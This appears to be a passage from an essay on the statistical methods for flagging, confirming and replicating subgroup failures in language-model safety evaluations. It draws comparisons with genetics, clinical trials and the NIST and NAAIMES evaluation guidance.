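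Thresholdout is also poorly suited to small slices because it works with averages over the whole dataset. Suppose a slice contains 5% of the prompts and the search overstates its failure rate by 20 percentage points. As a share of all responses, the failures in that slice are overstated by only one point. The experiment's threshold was four points, so Thresholdout would normally return the overstated figure.

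Dwork and colleagues' second method, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no and is easier to adapt. Suppose a holdout set reports only whether it confirms a slice, and is retired after two confirmations. Before the 20th check, there are 191 possible sequences of earlier answers with at most two confirmations. Multiplying the 20th p-value by 191 therefore corrects for anything the evaluator could have learned from those answers. This correction is small enough to be practical, but the method doesn't estimate the failure rate, which has to come from other data.

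### Choosing a remedy

If new responses are easy to collect, the evaluator should write fresh prompts for each flagged slice, measure it again and correct for the number of slices carried forward. This works no matter how the search found the slice. The evaluator should also write new prompts for each round of fixes, which is simpler than limiting access to an old holdout set.

New responses may be expensive or impossible to get, for example when experts must label them or the developer has withdrawn the model. In such cases, if the evaluator chose the candidate slices without using the failures, false coverage rate intervals suit a list of flagged slices. For a single slice flagged by a simple rule, a conditional interval is better if the result is far past the threshold. If the result only just passed it, the evaluator should report the slice as a lead, without a failure rate. The evaluator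 should do the same if an algorithm or a person used the failures to define the slice, until someone can collect new responses.

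## Replicating a finding before reporting it

A flagged slice can have a high failure rate on fresh prompts and still not be a real weakness. If one language model wrote every prompt about teenagers, or the judge overreacts to slang, the failure rate will come out high each time the evaluator measures it. Replication means repeating a measurement with something changed, and what it rules out depends on the change. The usual checks form a ladder:

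| What changes | What a repeated failure rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The samples, with the same prompts | A few unlucky responses | Something odd about those prompts |
| The prompts, with the same written membership rule | Luck in which prompts the search used | The habits of whoever wrote the prompts |
| The wording, or the way of generating the slice | A quirk of one template or prompt writer | A judge that errs in this slice |
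| The judge, or human labels in its place | One judge's mistakes | Bugs and undisclosed choices |
| The team | One team's bugs and choices | Something specific to this model version |
| The model version | A weakness of one version only | Causes that the versions share, such as training data |

The order is not strict. In a slice with only 18 flagged responses, people can read them all on the first day.

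### What each check adds

Resampling the same prompts can overturn a clean result as well as an alarming one. A prompt that fails 20% of the time will pass all three of three samples about half the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that prompts that looked safe in a few samples often failed in larger samples, even at temperature zero. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), failures appeared in many more risk categories with more samples per prompt.

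But resampling responses to the same prompts doesn't show whether the failure rate would hold on other prompts. If four of a slice's 60 prompts always fail and the rest never do, every rerun will give a failure rate of 6.7%, even though another 60 prompts from that slice might include none like those four.

An evaluator can test whether a finding replicates by running new prompts, provided the rule for which prompts belong to the slice stays as written. JANUS does this with a holdout check, and Madras and colleagues did it by sending 100 new queries for each pattern DISCO reported. The common mistake is to make the new sample too small. Suppose a search flags a slice with a 10% failure rate against a 2% reference. If the true rate is 10%, 54 responses give 80% power. But flagged rates tend to be too high, and if the true rate is 6%, that sample will confirm the failure only about 41% of the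 time. The evaluator should choose a sample size based on the smallest failure rate worth acting on. If that rate is 6%, 80% power takes 131 responses.

More prompts from the same generator will share its quirks. To test the finding about teenagers, one set of prompts could state the user's age, another could mention homework, and a third could come from real conversations. If the model fails only when the prompt states an age, the finding is narrower than "teenagers". Wording matters for capable systems too. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University researchers, 2026) reports that AI agents often coped with real technical faults, such as a service timing out, but failed when the same instruction was phrased differently.

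The instructions given to the judge can matter as much as those given to the model. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each one to the same responses from six models. Across the 12 versions, the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The effect was 39.6 percentage points for copyright and at most 5.4 for any other category. Copyright also had the highest average rate, so whether a search flagged it could depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. No version found a failure in the harassment category, so its rate didn't change.

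Zhang had no human labels, so nobody knows which version was right. A second judge can also make the same mistakes as the first, so human labels are the stronger check. The labeled responses should come from the flagged slice, because a random sample of 200 responses contains only about six from a slice that makes up 3% of the data.

Another team can catch errors that the first team would repeat. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies to admit several independent evaluation organizations and encourage them to share where their conclusions differ. A second team that reruns the first team's prompts with the first team's judge checks little more than the code, but if it receives only a blog post, a negative result is hard to interpret. For example, gersonkroiz failed to reproduce CrowdStrike's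 result, but the two tests had such different baselines that neither could confirm or refute the other.

### When the failure disappears in the next version

A claim that a model fails on Swahili medical prompts is about one version of that model. If the next version handles those prompts well, the original claim could still be true, because the developer may have fixed the problem or retraining may have removed it by accident.

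Retraining alone can change which prompts a model fails on. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) compared small models with a billion parameters on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Models that shared a pretraining run (the long first stage of training) but received their safety training examples in a different order failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. Repeating pretraining on the same data with a new random seed lowered the correlation to 0.811. In only 27% of pairs from these different pretraining runs did the same attack template, out of 91, work best against both models. But on the tenth of prompts that worked best against one model, a model from another pretraining run on the same data failed only about 7% less often. A weakness across a broad group of prompts may therefore survive retraining more often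 than a weakness to one exact prompt.

To check whether the original finding was real, the evaluator has to test the original version again. If it still fails and the new version doesn't, something changed between them. If the original no longer fails either, the first result may have been wrong, or the company hosting the model may have changed how it runs the model.

The evaluator should also compare the two versions directly, because testing each one separately can make a problem look fixed when it may not be. Suppose the old version fails on 18 of 300 prompts and the new one on 10. Against a 2% reference rate, the old version's result is highly significant and the new version's is not (p ≈ 0.08). Comparing 18 with 10 gives a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2, so the data are only weak evidence of an improvement.

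### Counting studies that agree

Methods that pool all the evidence test whether a slice fails in at least one study, so one very strong result can be enough. Suppose three teams test the same slice and get p-values of 0.000001, 0.5 and 0.5. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, gives a combined p-value of 0.00003, although two of the three studies found no evidence of failure.

Replication needs a stricter question, which the partial conjunction test supplies. Its null hypothesis is that fewer than u of the n studies have a real effect. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, a simple version is

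$$p_{u/n}=(n-u+1)\,p_{(u)}.$$

To test whether at least two of three studies have a real effect, the formula doubles the second-smallest p-value, so p-values of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.3 give 0.04. If only one study has a real effect, the second-smallest p-value can be 0.02 or less only if at least one of the two null studies has a p-value that low by chance. The probability of that is at most 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, even if the studies' results are correlated. When there are only two studies, the formula gives the larger p-value.

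The result depends on correcting each p-value for the search that produced it and on including every study. If the 0.001 came from a search of 1,000 slices, its Bonferroni-corrected value is 1. The three p-values are then 0.02, 0.3 and 1, and the test gives 0.6. Leaving out a study can also make the result too small. With the original p-values and a fourth team that found nothing, the multiplier for two of four would be three, and the test would give 0.06.

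The test also cannot detect a mistake that all the studies share. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses in one slice, every team that uses that judge will get a small p-value.

Two significant results for the same slice are weaker evidence of replication when they were found by comparing two long lists. Suppose two studies each test the same 1,000 slices with Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%. Each study has 100 slices with real problems, but none in common, perhaps because the teams wrote very different prompts. If both studies detect all their real problems, each list will have about 110 slices, of which roughly 10 are false, within the 10% limit. About two slices will appear on both lists, and any that do will be false replications, because no slice has a real problem in both studies.

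One solution is to take the larger of the two p-values for each slice and apply Benjamini-Hochberg to those. In this example, about 98% of the time it would report no slices. Another is to test in the second study only the slices that the first flagged, and correct for the number of slices tested there.

### Whether two searches found the same slice

Two searches rarely return identical rules. Suppose one team reports "Swahili and medicine" and another reports "Hausa and medicine". Each team should first apply the other's rule, unchanged, to its own data. If the model fails on Swahili medical questions at the ordinary rate in the second team's data, the second study hasn't replicated the first team's finding. Neither team has tested whether the model is weak on medical questions in African languages generally, so that broader claim is a new candidate and needs new prompts.

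The evaluator can measure how similar two slices are with the Jaccard index. This means applying both slices' rules to one large set of prompts and dividing the number that fit both rules by the number that fit at least one. If 300 of 10,000 prompts fit the first rule, 400 fit the second and 150 fit both, the index is 150/550, or 27%. Two unrelated slices of those sizes would share about 12 prompts, for an index of under 2%. The index is low even when one slice is contained in a much larger one, so the report should also give the share of each slice's failures that fall in the other.

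The same measure shows whether a single search is stable:

1. Draw half the prompt families at random.
2. Run the entire search again, including any steps in which a language model proposes slices.
3. Apply the top slice's rule to all the prompts and compute its overlap with the original slice.
4. Repeat this 100 times and report how often the overlap is at least 50%.

The comparison uses which prompts belong to each subgroup because two descriptions can be worded differently and cover the same prompts, or be worded similarly and cover different ones.

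An unstable slice has an unreliable description, even if some problem nearby is real, but stability doesn't rule out a fluke. If 20 failures occurred by chance among 300 responses, a random half of the data will contain about 10 of them among 150, and the search will often find the same cluster again. Detecting this kind of fluke requires new prompts.

### Standards from genetics and medicine

Geneticists reported false findings for a long time before they settled on a common rule. A genome-wide association study compares people with and without a disease at a million or more points in the genome. The customary threshold is a p-value of 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by one million, roughly the number of independent common variants in people of European ancestry. The threshold stays the same however many variants a team tests. Researchers then check whether the variant has an effect in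 the same direction in a separate group of people.

Safety evaluations should also require independent replication, using the same membership rule just as genetics requires the same variant. Genetics has a similar problem with overlapping slices, because people inherit neighboring variants together and the significant one may only be close to the one that matters. A fixed threshold is harder to apply to safety evaluations because a genome has a limited number of variants, while there are unlimited ways to describe a prompt. However, the maintainers of a shared benchmark with a fixed table of attributes could publish one threshold for everyone who searches it.

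Clinical trials are harder to repeat, because a second trial may take years. A well-known example of a chance subgroup finding comes from ISIS-2, a trial of more than 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks, published in 1988. Aspirin cut deaths from vascular causes by 23% over five weeks. When the researchers divided the patients by star sign, aspirin seemed slightly harmful for Geminis and Libras and cut deaths by 28% for everyone else. There are 66 ways to choose two star signs from twelve, so it is unsurprising that aspirin looked harmful for one pair by chance. Good results for a model need the same caution. If a model fails 10% of the time overall and 2% of the time in one slice, the lower rate may be due to chance.

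ICEMAN, a checklist from 2020, helps readers judge such claims. For trials, it asks:

- whether the researchers predicted the direction of the difference
- whether earlier evidence supports it
- whether a test that compares the subgroups directly makes chance unlikely
- whether the researchers tested only a few subgroups or allowed for the number
- whether they avoided arbitrary cutoffs on measures such as age.

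The last three questions suit a safety evaluation well. A subgroup such as "users under 17" is suspect if the data included exact ages and nobody had planned that cutoff. The first two questions matter less when the model is still available to test, because a few hundred new prompts are better evidence than an argument about plausibility. An outsider would probably not have predicted the fishing-trip failures in Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o, for example.

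In drug-safety monitoring, a statistical signal is the start of an investigation. *TreeScan™*, a workshop by Maro, Izem and colleagues for users of the tree-based scan, presents the method as a way to detect unexpected potential associations. Analysts then look for other explanations, often in patients' records, and may design a separate study of the flagged outcome. This caution is sensible because most of the signals in Kulldorff and colleagues' drug scan had a familiar explanation.

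All three fields developed these habits when new data were slow and expensive to get. In AI evaluations, the 131 responses needed to tell a 6% failure rate from 2% cost only $2.62 at two cents each, so researchers seldom have a good excuse for publishing a slice without testing it on new prompts. Using human labels or outside teams still takes money and time.

When new data are easy to generate, an evaluator can also keep repeating a replication until it succeeds. If a harmless slice gets ten replication attempts at the 0.05 level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will succeed. The evaluator should fix the number of attempts in advance and report every attempt.

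### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December. Its newest draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is instead about uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves what people can do.

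In one of two comments on AI 800-2 that bear on subgroup failures, Princeton researchers credit the draft for its advice on statistical uncertainty, item-level results and qualified claims. They ask for tests with reworded prompts, reports of worst-case results, and repeated runs as a basic requirement. They want repeated runs because a developer can target a fix at tasks that fail every time, but not at failures that occur on different tasks from run to run.

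The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organizations signed, asks for separate results for each legally protected group in high-stakes uses. It also asks NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm. The Alliance, which tested how models recommend houses to buyers, warns that an evaluation breaks if its judge model is withdrawn. Evaluators who keep every response can have a later judge model or a person relabel the old data.

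Neither comment mentions that breaking results down into more subgroups produces more false findings. The housing letter lists seven protected characteristics and seven priority fields, such as lending and health care. Testing each of the 49 combinations at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time if the tests were independent and no group had a problem.

The other main document is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July as the network's first best-practice guidance. It contains much that a subgroup search needs. It tells evaluators to check judges against human labels and to record the model version, the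 provider and the settings. Its glossary calls preregistration (fixing the research plan before collecting data) best practice.

It also tells evaluators to adjust their methods on one set of items and report results from another, with 20–30% of the items in the second set as a starting point. That share is too small for many slices, since a slice with 300 responses would have only 60 to 90 left for the final check. The document adds, however, that the absolute size of a set usually matters more than the percentage.

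The bigger problem is that the network excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results, though it may cover these later. So its guidance has no standard for when an evaluator may report that a model fails for one group. Nothing in NIST's announcement or the two comments suggests that AI 800-2 has one either.

### Lead, confirmed, replicated

A simple format with three grades would fill that gap:

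| Grade | Evidence | What the report can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | A search flagged the slice, or someone noticed a pattern | The slice needs checking, with no estimate of its failure rate |
| Confirmed | On new prompts under a fixed rule, the failure rate exceeds the stated tolerance after correction for every slice carried forward, and people have checked the labels in the slice | A failure rate with an interval, for one model version and one source of prompts |
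| Replicated | Another team found the failure again with prompts written another way and with a different judge or human labels, and a partial conjunction test over all the studies gives 0.05 or less | A failure of that model version that doesn't depend on one team's prompts or judge |

Each grade applies to one model version. CrowdStrike's 27.2% for a Tibetan industrial control system would be graded a lead, because the figure comes from the same data that was searched to find it.

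For every slice it names, the report should disclose:

- the number of candidates searched, including abandoned ones and alternative descriptions
- how the search proposed them, and whether it used the failure labels
- the exact membership rule, and the model that applied it if one did
- the reference rate, the tolerance, the error rate and the correction
- the numbers of responses, prompts and prompt families in the slice
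- the model version, provider, system prompt, sampling settings and dates
- the judge's version and full instructions, with its error rates in the slice
- every attempt to replicate the finding, including those that failed
- the failure rate that the study could have detected with 80% power.

The number of candidate slices is the hardest item in a report for readers to reconstruct. If a language model proposed slices over several days and nobody kept count, researchers should report that the count is unknown and treat any slice they found as a lead until someone tests it on new prompts.

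### Acting on a lead

People may get hurt while evaluators replicate a finding. If a chatbot really encourages self-harm in one in five conversations with teenagers, spending a month arranging an outside replication could do far more damage than a false alarm.

An evaluator can finish the early checks within a day or two by resampling the prompts, writing new ones and reading the flagged responses. Most of the delay comes from bringing in another team. The developer can act on the unconfirmed finding before it is reported publicly, for instance by sending conversations from the suspected subgroup to a stricter safety filter.

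Replication matters for claims about how often a failure happens and whether one group suffers it more than others. It isn't needed to show that a failure can happen, because a single verified transcript of a model giving a user working instructions for a nerve agent proves that it can.

Even an easy mitigation has drawbacks. A filter that blocks questions about medication doses in Swahili would deprive Swahili speakers of useful answers, with no benefit to them if the lead was false. The developer should pick a measure that is easy to undo, test it on harmless prompts from the same slice, and set a date to remove it unless new data confirm the problem. It should also keep the unmodified version available, because the mitigation will hide the failure from the people trying to confirm it.

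The decision is harder when a developer receives a severe lead and does nothing. Outside evaluators can't install a filter, so publishing may be their only way to protect users. They should then publish, with the word "lead" in the headline and the number of candidates beside it. They can make this situation less likely by sending the developer the lead privately on the first day, along with the prompts and a publication date a few weeks away.
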